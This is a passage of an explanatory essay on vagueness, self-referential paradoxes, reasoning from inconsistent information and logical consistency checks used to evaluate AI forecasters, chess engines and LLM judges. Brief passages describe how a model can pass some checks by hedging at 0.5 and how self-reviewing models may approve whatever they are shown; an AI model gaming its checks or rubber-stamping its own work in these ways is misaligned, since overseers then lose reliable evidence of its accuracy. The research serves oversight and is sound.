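where the uncertainty of a statement is 1 minus its probability. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, gives the example of ten premises with a probability of 0.9 each, which can validly lead to a conclusion with a probability of 0. If each step of the heap argument has an uncertainty of 0.0001, the conclusion after 100 steps has an uncertainty of at most 0.01. After 10,000 steps the limit is 1, so the premises no longer guarantee anything. The same is true of any automatic checker that chains thousands of nearly certain rules. (It is also why an author can believe every sentence in her book and still expect a mistake somewhere.)

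Dorothy Edgington built a theory of vagueness on this result. She assigns statements "verities", which measure how close they are to clearly true and behave like probabilities. Each step of the heap argument has a verity just below 1, and the small shortfalls add up until the conclusion has a verity of 0.

Keefe objects that people usually believe the general rule, that one grain never makes the difference, and believe the individual steps because of it. Edgington's theory gives such a rule a verity of 0, which makes it plainly false, and doesn't explain why it seems so convincing. This is also a problem for engineers, because they would write down the general rule, not 10,000 separate steps.

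### Tall or not tall?

More measurement doesn't settle a borderline case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes doubts about whether someone is obese that persist until we suspect the problem lies in the concept of obesity, not in our tests for it. The same kind of doubt could arise if engineers require a model to label a man of 1.80 metres as either "tall" or "not tall".

Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, think that one of the labels is correct. In their view, "tall" has a sharp boundary, but nobody can know where it is, so a model that picks the correct label near the boundary is right by luck, as is the person who labelled the training data. Epistemicists can keep classical logic unchanged, but they have to suppose that facts about usage that nobody can fully know determine a precise height in a way nobody can specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites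 Paradox* (1997) compares this to a "just so" story.

Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine's work from 1975, think that the meaning of "tall" leaves the boundary open. People could draw it at 1.78 metres, 1.83 metres or many other heights without misusing the word. Supervaluationists count a statement as true if it holds for every such boundary, false if it fails for every one, and neither otherwise. For a man between 1.78 and 1.83 metres, "he is tall" is neither true nor false, but "he is tall or he is not tall" is true because it holds for every boundary. Engineers can therefore require a model to output the whole "or" statement, but if they require it to output one half, the output won't be true. Oddly, the theory also makes "there is a number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap" true, although there is no particular number of which this is true.

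Degree theorists give "he is tall" a value such as 0.5. In many of their theories, an "and" statement takes the lower of its two values. If Tim is slightly taller than Tek, "Tim is tall" might get 0.55 and "Tek is tall" 0.5. "Tek is tall and Tim is not tall" then gets 0.45, although it ought to be plainly false. Edgington's values, which she calls verities, give the statement 0, because counting Tek as tall means counting Tim as tall too. Critics also commonly complain that nobody can say where the numbers come from. Decock and Douven (2017) try to derive Edgington's numbers from the way our concepts relate to each other.

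| Theory | "He is tall", in a borderline case | "He is tall or he is not tall" | A forced choice of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | True or false, but nobody can know which | True | A guess |
| Supervaluationism | Neither true nor false | True | An assertion that isn't true |
| Degrees, with "or" taking the higher value | 0.5 | 0.5 | Rounds 0.5 up or down |
| Edgington's verities | 0.5 | 1 | Rounds 0.5 up or down |

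Adding a third label, "borderline", doesn't remove the difficulty, because the model then has to draw two sharp lines instead of one, and borderline cases don't begin at any obvious height. Diana Raffman, who keeps classical logic, argues that competent speakers working down a series of heights or ages may stop applying a word at any of several points, and that each choice is arbitrary. If she is right, a checker that accepts only one stopping point will mark acceptable answers as errors.

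All these theories agree that if Tek is tall, then Tim, who is taller, is tall as well. Engineers can therefore require a model to get the clear cases right and never to call one man tall while denying that a taller man is. The ordering rule applies only if the two men belong to the same comparison group, since a tall ten-year-old may be shorter than a man who isn't tall. For heaps, the grains have to be arranged in a similar way, because 10,000 grains spread across a floor don't make a heap.

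Engineers can also replace "tall" with "at least 1.85 metres". They can enforce this convention strictly as long as the output uses the same words. If the output still uses "tall", readers will take it in the ordinary sense.

A threshold helps only with vagueness. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), a taxonomy of what can go wrong when language models settle on a single reading of an unclear term, also covers words with several distinct meanings. It notes that "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and that each of these is also vague. Suppose a model calls a rumour harmless in one answer, meaning that it injures nobody, and harmful in another, because it could ruin a career. A contradiction check would report an error, although both answers are correct.

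### A question with no correct answer

A checker might ask a language model, "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" and accept only a truthful yes or no. "Yes" is wrong because the answer wasn't "no", and "no" is wrong because it was. Every model will fail, so the checker can't learn anything about a model from its failure.

This question is a relative of the liar paradox. Let L be the sentence "L is not true".

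1. Suppose that L is true. Since L is the sentence "L is not true", it follows that L is not true.
2. Suppose instead that L is not true. Then the sentence "L is not true" is correct. But that sentence is L, so L is true.

Both suppositions lead to a contradiction. If x is 1 when L is true and 0 when it isn't, the constraint is

x = 1 − x

Neither 0 nor 1 satisfies x = 1 − x, but a network that outputs probabilities can satisfy it with x = 0.5. The loss (x − (1 − x))² would then be zero, and the training would look successful. No evidence could settle the matter, though a reader might take the 0.5 to mean that the model is unsure in the way it would be about a coin toss.

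The loop isn't always visible in a single sentence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011), Max says that Agnes's claim is true, and Agnes says that Max's claim is not true. Neither mentions their own claim, but together they produce the same contradiction. People can also create a liar sentence by accident, as when someone writes "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" on a blackboard without realizing that she is in room 101. A program that checks only the wording would miss the self-reference.

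### Curry's paradox

The logician Haskell Curry described a related paradox in 1942. Let k be the sentence "If k is true, then all numbers are prime". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017) sets out the argument in six steps:

1. Suppose that k is true.
2. Then, because of what k is, if k is true, all numbers are prime.
3. From steps 1 and 2, all numbers are prime.
4. So far this depends on the supposition. What it establishes is that if k is true, then all numbers are prime.
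5. But the sentence in step 4 is k, so k is true.
6. From steps 4 and 5, all numbers are prime.

The same argument works with any other claim in place of "all numbers are prime", so it would prove anything. Unlike the liar paradox, it doesn't use the word "not".

Curry sentences are harder for a program to catch than liar sentences. A program that looks for a way to make all its rules true will fail if one of them is a liar sentence, and the failure is a warning. A Curry sentence produces no such failure. An example is the sentence k, "If k is true, then the invoice is correct". In classical logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so if k were false, it would also be true, which is impossible. The only solution is that k is true and the invoice is correct, so the program reports that the invoice is correct without any warning.

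### Levels, gaps and true contradictions

Alfred Tarski's solution, from the 1930s, divides language into levels. Sentences on the lowest level don't contain the word "true". The second level has "true₁", which applies only to those sentences, the third has "true₂", which applies to sentences on the first two levels, and so on. To describe itself, L would have to be on a higher level than itself, so nobody can write it.

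Tarski's system also rules out harmless sentences. Suppose two auditors each write a report that ends by stating that everything in the other report is true. Each statement would have to be on a higher level than the other, so the system cannot include both. Saul Kripke made this objection to fixed levels in 1975 and proposed a way to keep a single word "true".

Kripke's procedure first assigns truth values to sentences that don't contain "true", such as "Snow is white". It then assigns values to sentences that apply "true" to those, such as "'Snow is white' is true", and repeats this step until no more sentences can be given a value. Kripke calls the sentences that get a value grounded. L is ungrounded because its value depends on itself, so it is neither true nor false. The same holds for "L is true or L is not true".

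If one auditor's report contains an ordinary mistake, the other auditor's statement is false, which makes the first auditor's statement false too. If neither report contains a mistake, the two statements depend only on each other and get no value. Similarly, Curry's k is true if the invoice is correct for other reasons. Otherwise k gets no value, so it can no longer be used to prove anything about the invoice.

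The main objection to Kripke's theory is that its supporters want to say that L is not true, but the theory doesn't allow this statement to be true, because the statement is L itself. Describing the gap with a new term, such as "not determinately true", leads to a new liar sentence that uses that term. Philosophers call this a revenge paradox.

Graham Priest accepts the liar argument and concludes that L is both true and not true. He keeps the rule that every sentence is either true or not true, but gives up the principle that anything follows from a contradiction. He can therefore describe L, but critics doubt that he can say an ordinary sentence is true and nothing else. His solution doesn't cover Curry's paradox, which contains no contradiction to accept, so he has to weaken the rules for "if" to block that argument. Some logicians reject the rule of contraction, which lets an argument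 use one supposition twice, as Curry's does when it uses "k is true" in steps 2 and 3.

In Kripke's theory, a grounded statement and the claim that it is true always have the same value, which is a useful constraint. Paul Horwich proposed keeping this constraint for every statement where it causes no trouble, but Vann McGee proved in 1992 that there are infinitely many ways to choose a largest possible trouble-free collection, and that no program could list the members of any such collection. Engineers need a simpler rule. In a finite set of statements, a program can follow each use of "true" to the statements it refers to, and reject any statement that leads back to itself. This would exclude the auditors' harmless statements as well as the liar.

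### What follows from a contradiction?

Suppose one sensor reports that a valve is open and another reports that it isn't. By the argument that made Frege's system useless, the two reports together imply every statement, even those unrelated to the valve. Logicians call this principle explosion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic*, most standard logics have it, and so does intuitionistic logic, so giving up the excluded middle doesn't prevent explosion. A logic without explosion is called paraconsistent.

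Contradictions affect training differently. Let a be a model's output for "the valve is open", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the engineers add both reports as soft constraints, the loss is

(1 − a)² + a²

No output makes this zero. The lowest value is 0.5, at a = 0.5. If the two rules have weights w₁ and w₂, the best output is w₁/(w₁ + w₂), so if someone accidentally enters the first rule three times, the output rises to 0.75 even though nothing about the valve has changed.

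The two rules also don't cancel out when there is real evidence. If a correct label showing that the valve is shut is added with the same weight as each rule, the loss becomes (1 − a)² + 2a², and the best output is 1/3 instead of the correct 0. If the penalties are absolute distances, the two rules alone give a loss of |1 − a| + |a|, which is 1 for every output from 0 to 1, so the model can give any answer in that range. The slightest difference in weight then moves the best output to 0 or 1.

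Contradictory hard constraints permit no output, which is why Patel and Damiano's model returned no answers when its rules conflicted. The lack of answers at least makes the problem obvious, whereas soft constraints still produce a plausible-looking number.

### Reasoning from three statements

People still need to draw conclusions from conflicting reports. Take these three statements:

1. The valve is open.
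2. The valve is not open.
3. If the valve is open, water is flowing.

Rescher and Manor (1970), in *On inference from inconsistent premisses*, start by finding the maximal consistent subsets, which are the consistent groups of statements that would become inconsistent if any other statement from the list were added. Here there are two, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The first implies that water is flowing, but the second leaves this open.

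A conclusion is a weak consequence if at least one of these subsets implies it, and an inevitable consequence if all of them do. Weak consequences can contradict each other, as "the valve is open" and "the valve is not open" do in this example. Inevitable consequences can't contradict each other, but there may be few of them. Here they include statement 3 but don't settle whether the valve is open or whether water is flowing.

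*A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations* (Batens, 2003) discusses several alternatives. One, the argued consequence relation, accepts a conclusion if some subset implies it and none implies its opposite, so it never accepts both a statement and its negation. In the example, it accepts neither claim about the valve but does accept that water is flowing. This seems too generous, because the only reason to think water is flowing is the disputed report that the valve is open.

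Rescher and Manor also let people prefer some subsets to others. If the first sensor is more reliable, the engineers can use only {1, 3} and conclude that the valve is open and water is flowing. Roos (2024), in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, and Gerhard Brewka use preferred subsets in this way. A bad ranking can lead to a wrong conclusion, as it can when beliefs are ranked by entrenchment.

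Belnap (1977), in *A Useful Four-Valued Logic*, avoids choosing between subsets. He imagines a computer that answers questions using information from several sources, any of which may be wrong. For each basic claim, the computer records one of four values: told true, told false, told both, or told nothing. *On Many-logic modal structures and information-based logics* (2026) notes that Michael Dunn had already studied the four values in 1966, and that Belnap's contribution was this interpretation of them.

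In the example, the computer records "told both" for the valve and "told nothing" for the water. In Belnap's logic, statement 3 means "the valve is not open, or water is flowing". Someone has told the computer that the valve is not open, so it also counts statement 3 as told true. All three statements are told true, but the computer has no information about the water, so it doesn't conclude that water is flowing. For the same reason, it can't conclude that the Moon is made of cheese.

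| Conclusion | Classical logic | At least one subset | Every subset | Belnap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The valve is open | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, and also its opposite |
| Water is flowing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| If the valve is open, water is flowing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Moon is made of cheese | Yes | No | No | No |

Values also combine in ways that may seem strange at first. In *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026), which checks these rules in the proof assistant Lean, joining "told both" and "told nothing" with "and" gives "told false". Suppose a computer has been told both that a valve is open and that it is not, but has been told nothing about whether water is flowing. The statement "the valve is open and water is flowing" is told false because its first part has been told false. It is not also told true, because that would require both parts to have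 been told true.

Belnap's logic blocks some ordinary inferences even when there is no contradiction. Suppose the computer has only statements 1 and 3. The obvious conclusion is that water is flowing, and Rescher and Manor's method gives that result because the two statements are consistent and form a single subset. But Belnap's logic doesn't allow this step in general, because the valve's status might be "told both". Engineers who want the conclusion have to add a separate check that nobody has reported the valve shut.

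The four values could also be useful with language models. An engineer can ask a model separately whether it can confirm a claim and whether it can refute it. If the model answers yes to both, it has contradictory information, and if it answers no to both, it has none. A single probability of 0.5 would not distinguish these two cases.

Some contradictions are no reason to discard a report. In *A Variable Occurrence-Centric Framework for Inconsistency Handling*, Salhi (2025) considers two laboratories that examine the same patient, whose temperature is 39 °C. One laboratory counts 39 °C and above as high, and the other 40 °C and above, so one reports a high temperature and the other doesn't. Each of Rescher and Manor's subsets would leave out one of the reports. Salhi's method keeps both by treating "high" as a different term in each, which is the right repair in this case.

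### Testing a set of rules

Engineers should make their terms precise before they look for contradictions. For example, if both laboratories report the temperature in degrees, the conflict between their reports disappears. Engineers should also state the comparison group for words such as "tall" and choose one meaning for words such as "harmful". If they can't find a precise replacement, they can still require correct rankings and correct answers in clear cases.

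The next test is whether any rule depends on its own truth, directly or through other rules. This test has to come before the one for contradictions, because a Curry sentence would pass the contradiction test and still make the set imply something false. Rules such as "every statement in this database is true" need particular care, but engineers can usually limit them to statements that don't mention truth.

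The remaining test is joint satisfiability, which means that at least one possible situation makes all the rules true together. Checking the rules in pairs isn't enough, and neither is checking the rules without any data. For instance, a database might contain these rules:

- All birds fly.
- No penguin flies.
- All penguins are birds.

A program will report that the three rules are satisfiable, because they are all true in a world without penguins. The contradiction appears only when someone adds a penguin. Engineers should therefore repeat the test with at least one example of everything the rules mention, and with combinations likely to occur in use.

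When the test fails, the program should report a minimal inconsistent subset, a group of statements that contradict each other but become consistent if any one of them is removed. Here it consists of the three rules and the statement that a certain animal is a penguin. A large set of rules may contain many such groups, and any repair must remove or change at least one statement in each. Logic doesn't determine which statement to change, but anyone who knows about penguins would restrict the first rule.

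Writing rules in small pieces also helps. Salhi points out that methods based on subsets treat each statement as a single unit. If someone has entered "the valve is open and the tank is full" as one statement, a program that rejects it because of the valve also loses the information about the tank.

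## What do logical consistency checks show about an AI model?

Once a set of rules is free of contradictions, engineers can use it to test a model whose answers they can't verify. A consistency check compares several outputs of one model to see whether they can all be correct. Suppose a model gives a football team a 0.3 chance of winning the final and a 0.2 chance of reaching it. At least one of these numbers is wrong, because a team can't win a final without reaching it, but the check doesn't show which.

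Five checks are common. In the table, P(A) is the probability that the model gives to A.

| Check | Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.6 for rain, 0.6 for no rain |
| Paraphrase | P(A) is the same however A is worded | 0.3 for "prices will fall", 0.5 for "prices will go down" |
| Implication | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.3 for winning the final, 0.2 for reaching it |
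| Conjunction | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 0.8 for rain, 0.7 for wind, 0.4 for both |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.5 for rain, 0.4 for wind if it rains, 0.3 for both |

In the conjunction example, there is a 0.2 chance of no rain and a 0.3 chance of no wind. The chance that at least one is absent is therefore at most 0.5, so the model should give rain and wind together a probability of at least 0.5. All five conditions assume that the questions avoid vague words and self-reference.

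### A certain loss

The usual argument for obeying such rules is that a model that breaks them can be sold a combination of bets that is certain to lose money, or can sell one. A model that gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 treats 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. If it also gives 0.6 to no rain, it treats 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the day stays dry. Someone can then sell the model both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one will pay out, so the model loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If the model had given 0.4 to each, someone could buy both tickets from it for 80 cents and collect $1, and the model would again lose 20 cents.

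Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Nobody can make one against probabilities that obey all the rules of probability.

Pricing the two tickets at a total of $1.20 is a mistake even if the model refuses to bet or to buy both together, because the pair is worth exactly $1 in any weather. A serious limitation is that the argument rules out only guaranteed losses. A model that gives rain in the Sahara a probability of 0.99 every day, and no rain 0.01, is consistent, but it would lose money almost every day to anyone who knew the climate.

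Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn the betting argument into a measure of how inconsistent a model is. They imagine a market that starts at the model's probabilities and moves its prices as someone trades, and they calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee. For a probability p for an event and q for its negation, this is

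−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The guaranteed profit is about 0.04 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6, and about 0.01 for 0.5 and 0.6, which is the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but the guaranteed profit is almost six times as large as for 0.5 and 0.6. This makes sense because the model has put the chance that the event won't happen at 11% in one answer and 1% in the other.

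### Chess, forecasts and bail

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human and rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. People can't say what the right rating is, but they know that some changes shouldn't affect it. For example, rotating the board shouldn't change the rating if there are no pawns and neither side can castle.

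In 200,000 positions of this kind, rotating or mirroring the board changed the rating by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. In 400,000 positions from a database of games, playing the engine's recommended move changed the rating by that much in 0.2% of cases, and playing the only legal move did so in 0.05%. In one of the failures, from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but put the chance at zero once Black had made that move.

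A player can therefore be superhuman overall and still make errors that an amateur can recognize. Increasing the engine's search eightfold cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also wrote a program to search for positions likely to cause failures, and it found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. A low failure rate on random positions is thus weak evidence about what a determined opponent could find.

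They then tested two language models on forecasting questions and counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule, P(A if B) × P(B) = P(B if A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

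These models are now old, so we can infer little about current ones from their rates, but the unevenness of the results is more interesting. GPT-4 was much more consistent than its predecessor on three of the checks but hardly better on Bayes' rule. When the researchers told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, its strong negation violations fell to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose to 17.3%.

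One of the consistency rules was also slightly wrong. It required forecasts of the men's 100-metre world record never to rise in later years, since nobody can set a record with a slower time. But officials can also annul a record. The official record rose from 9.83 to 9.92 seconds after they annulled Ben Johnson's 1987 time because he had used drugs.

The last test concerned legal decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decided again after the researchers made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail to the real suspect but granted it to the same suspect with a worse record. A different model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

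Logical consistency checks can find errors in a model's answers even when nobody knows the right answer. Fluri and colleagues warn that passing simple checks is not enough reason to trust a model completely.

### Which checks track accuracy?

If more consistent models were also more accurate, consistency checks could be used to judge accuracy without the right answers. Paleka and colleagues tested this on questions whose outcomes they knew but the models didn't. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

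They built forecasters from eight language models and compared each one's Brier score with its average violation of ten checks. The table gives the correlations for eight of the checks. A high positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations tended to be less accurate. The last column shows how a model would do if it answered 0.5 to every question.

| Check | Questions from prediction websites | Questions from news stories | Always answering 0.5 |
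|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 | Fails |
| Conditional probability with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | Fails |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 | Passes |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | Passes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | Passes |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 | Passes |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | Fails |
| Limits on P(A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | Passes |

A model that always answers 0.5 passes the negation check, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the conjunction check, because 0.5 lies between the limits of 0 and 0.5. It fails the conditional check because it gives 0.5 to both events happening together, when the check requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. On the news questions, the three checks that this strategy fails are the ones that correlate most strongly with accuracy. This may be because a model can pass the other checks by hedging, whereas these three require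 it to give different events different probabilities that are consistent with each other. The pattern is weaker on the questions from prediction websites, where one of the three has a correlation of only 0.20.

The correlations come from only about a dozen forecasters, so those near zero could easily be due to chance. Better models may also be more consistent and more accurate without one causing the other. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so the conditional check was a better guide to forecasting ability than the exam.

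Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to the values that a trader exploiting their inconsistencies would have chosen. The adjusted forecasts became more consistent on the check used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. This would be expected if consistency is mostly a result of good forecasting. If a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two wordings of one question, replacing both with 0.5 makes them consistent but adds no information about the event.

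The reverse experiment, training for accuracy rather than consistency, gave uneven results. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster, on about 52,000 questions generated from news stories. The rewards depended on whether its answers were right and its stated confidence was justified. The trained model rivalled much larger ones. Its average consistency violation fell by 75% on the conjunction check, 67% on implication, 33% on paraphrase and 15% on conditional probability, but rose by 46% on negation.

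The increase on negation is smaller than it sounds. The average guaranteed profit went from 0.043 to 0.063, which is roughly the difference between answering 0.60 to both an event and its negation and answering 0.62 to both. Even so, engineers who had judged the training by the negation check alone would have concluded that it had made the model worse. (The overall improvement is unclear, because the paper's main text puts it at 44% and its detailed results at 15%.)

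### Training on logical rules

Engineers can also put the rules directly into training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, proposed a penalty that works for any rule built from "and", "or" and "not". It treats each of the model's answers as an independent coin toss with the model's own probability, calculates the chance that the tosses satisfy the rule, and takes the negative logarithm:

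L = −log Σ Π pᵢ Π (1 − pᵢ)

The sum covers every combination of true and false statements that the rule permits. Within each combination, the first product covers the true statements and the second covers the false ones. Since only the permitted combinations matter, two ways of writing the same rule always give the same penalty.

The simplest rule was that an image of a handwritten digit shows exactly one of the ten digits. With 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, adding a penalty for breaking this rule raised a network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. The rule doesn't favour any digit, so the network had to learn from the labels which digit was which, while the penalty trained it to choose one digit confidently for each unlabelled image. A cruder penalty that only discouraged uncertain answers reached 96.3%, so most of the gain probably came from making the network more confident.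 When every image had a label, the rule made almost no difference.

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) applied the same penalty to language models and called the trained models LoCo-LMs. They had found that LLaMa-2 70b answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. One of their example rules is that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal.

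Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "a daffodil is a flower" and 0.4 to "a daffodil is mortal". The rule that flowers are mortal forbids only one combination, a flower that isn't mortal, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The permitted combinations have the remaining 0.46, so the penalty is −ln 0.46, or 0.78. Raising the probability of "mortal" to 0.9 reduces the penalty to 0.09. But lowering the probability of "flower" to 0.1 instead reduces it to 0.06, so the model can satisfy the rule better by denying that a daffodil is a flower.

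Calanzone and colleagues prevent this by combining rules with known facts. If their database lists the daffodil as a flower, both statements must be true. The penalty becomes −ln(0.9 × 0.4), and the model can reduce it only by raising the two probabilities.

With few known facts to learn from, their models were more accurate and more consistent than models trained on the facts alone. They also did better than a method that leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate program to correct contradictory answers. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), reports that about 90% of the statements in the data were false, so ordinary training taught the model to call almost everything false. A model that calls every statement false satisfies every rule of the form "if A, then B", because it never labels A true.

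The method makes a model consistent with whatever rules its trainers supply, including rules such as "Peach implies Mario" that are logical only in form. Calanzone and colleagues expect a model that learns "if an albatross is a bird, it can fly" to infer that a cockerel can fly too, but the same generalization would also lead it to infer, falsely, that penguins can fly.

### Agreement is not correctness

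When several models judge the same work, engineers can compare the judges in the same way. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) considers language models that grade other models' answers. Two judges can't both be right if they give the same answer different grades, but they may both be wrong even if they give it the same grade.

Disagreements can put a limit on the judges' accuracy even when nobody knows the correct grades. Suppose that two judges mark 100 answers as right or wrong and disagree on 30. One of them must be wrong on each of those 30, so at least one judge made 15 or more mistakes. If the engineers require 90% accuracy from both judges, they know that at least one has fallen short, though not which. If the judges agree on all 100 answers, each may have made any number of mistakes from 0 to 100.

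*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, a companion paper by Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), adds that the test itself may be at fault. In a well-known set of comparisons between chatbot answers, human experts agreed with each other only about 80% of the time. Some of those comparisons may have no single right answer, and disagreeing on them doesn't show that either judge was careless.

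Agreement is especially weak evidence when a model judges its own work. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked each of ten models to produce something with a stated property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether its output had that property. They also measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for their scores on a medical exam.

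The two kinds of check measure different things, so this result need not contradict the ones on forecasting. A forecaster has to give numbers that satisfy an equation, which is hard to do by accident. In most of the self-review tests, a model can score well by approving whatever it is shown, and a model that readily approves an incomplete answer may also be more likely to give one. Mancoridis and Hitzig say that more work is needed to separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. Their result also depends only on differences between ten models. Within any one model, greater consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes about it.

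### The preface paradox

Inconsistent beliefs can seem reasonable, as in a case the philosopher David Makinson described in 1965. An author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that some of her claims are surely false. Her beliefs can't all be true, but each is well supported.

The arithmetic is on her side. If the book makes 100 independent claims and each has a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is

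0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

She should therefore think the book probably contains a mistake. With 300 such claims, the probability that they are all true is 0.05.

Makinson concluded that a person can rationally hold beliefs she knows to be inconsistent. Gilbert Harman drew a broader lesson in *Change in View* (1986), distinguishing logic from reasoning. Logic determines which statements can be true together, but not what a person should do when she discovers that her beliefs can't all be true. She may have no good way to find the mistake, or no time to look for it. Harman thought it could then be reasonable to keep the inconsistent beliefs, as long as she avoided drawing arbitrary conclusions from them.

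David Christensen argued in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004) that the trouble comes from treating belief as yes or no. On his view, logic applies to degrees of belief through the rules of probability. The author can assign a probability of 0.99 to each claim, 0.37 to all of them being true, and 0.63 to at least one being false. These numbers obey the rules of probability, so nobody could make a Dutch book against her.

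Philosophers who want yes-or-no beliefs to be consistent argue that people rely on combining them. Someone who believes each premise of a valid argument is supposed to accept its conclusion, and it is hard to see why she should if she needn't believe the premises jointly. Degrees of belief offer an answer. By Adams's result about uncertainty, if she believes each of three premises to degree 0.99, she should believe the conclusion to degree at least 0.97, so short arguments still support their conclusions almost as strongly. Hannes Leitgeb has proposed another answer, in which an author who publishes a book commits herself only to the view that the vast majority of its claims are true.

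The paradox matters for oversight because many checks turn probabilities into yes or no. If a program counts any probability above 0.6 as "yes", a model with the author's probabilities would answer "yes" to each of the 100 claims and "yes" to "at least one of these claims is false". The program would report a contradiction, although a check on the probabilities themselves would find none. If engineers then trained the model to remove the contradiction, it would have to deny either a claim that is 99% likely to be true or the statement that at least one claim is false, which is 63% likely to be true. Denying one claim would make the answers consistent, but the probability that the other 99 are all true would still be only 0.37.

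When statements contradict each other, at least one must be false, so their uncertainties (1 minus the probability of each) must add up to at least 1. With two statements, at least one has a probability of 0.5 or less, so a model that was confident of both has made a serious error. With 101 statements, however, every one could have a probability of 0.99. Engineers who find many contradictions in a model's answers should therefore start with those that involve the fewest statements.

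## What happened in experiments when a built-in physical constraint was right, and when it was wrong?

Building a correct physical constraint into a neural network usually makes its outputs more consistent, but not always more accurate. A wrong constraint can do more harm than leaving the physics out. But in one small experiment, a false symmetry helped on cases unlike the training data.

### Forces that conserve energy

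Chemists simulate a liquid by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms a tiny step, and repeating this many thousands of times. Quantum calculations of the forces are slow, so chemists train networks to imitate them. One kind of network predicts the potential energy V of the whole arrangement and gets the force on each atom from the derivative,

f = −∂V/∂r

where r is the atom's position. With such forces, atoms that return to their starting positions have gained no energy on the way, so the simulation conserves energy. Another kind of network predicts the forces directly. This avoids the derivative, which makes a network two to three times slower to run, but it gives no guarantee of energy conservation.

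The constraint is correct here, because the quantum forces come from an energy. *The dark side of the forces* (Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti, 2025) compared the two approaches on liquid water. The direct network's force errors were nearly 30% larger. In a simulation of an isolated sample of water, whose temperature should have stayed roughly constant, the direct network heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), and a useful simulation can last a thousand picoseconds. ORB, a direct-force model for materials in general, heated the water about ten times faster, although its developers had not trained it on this data set.

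Small errors in force can have this effect because they add up. Suppose a particle moves around a circle of radius 1, and the network adds a false force of 0.01 in the direction of travel. Each lap adds 2π × 0.01 (about 0.06) units of energy, and 100 laps add 6.3. A test of individual forces would show an error of 0.01. Bigi and colleagues scored each network from 0, for forces that conserve energy exactly, to 1, for forces with no energy-conserving part. The direct water network scored 0.004.

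Chemists can counteract the heating with a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' speeds. A strong thermostat acting on each atom separately kept the average temperature within 0.1 degrees of the target but slowed the atoms' diffusion about fivefold. The simulation therefore had to run longer, which cancelled the gain in speed. A thermostat acting on all the atoms together disturbed their motion less and kept the average within 0.3 degrees. But the oxygen atoms were 10 degrees too hot and the hydrogen atoms 4 degrees too cold, which a check on the average alone would have missed.

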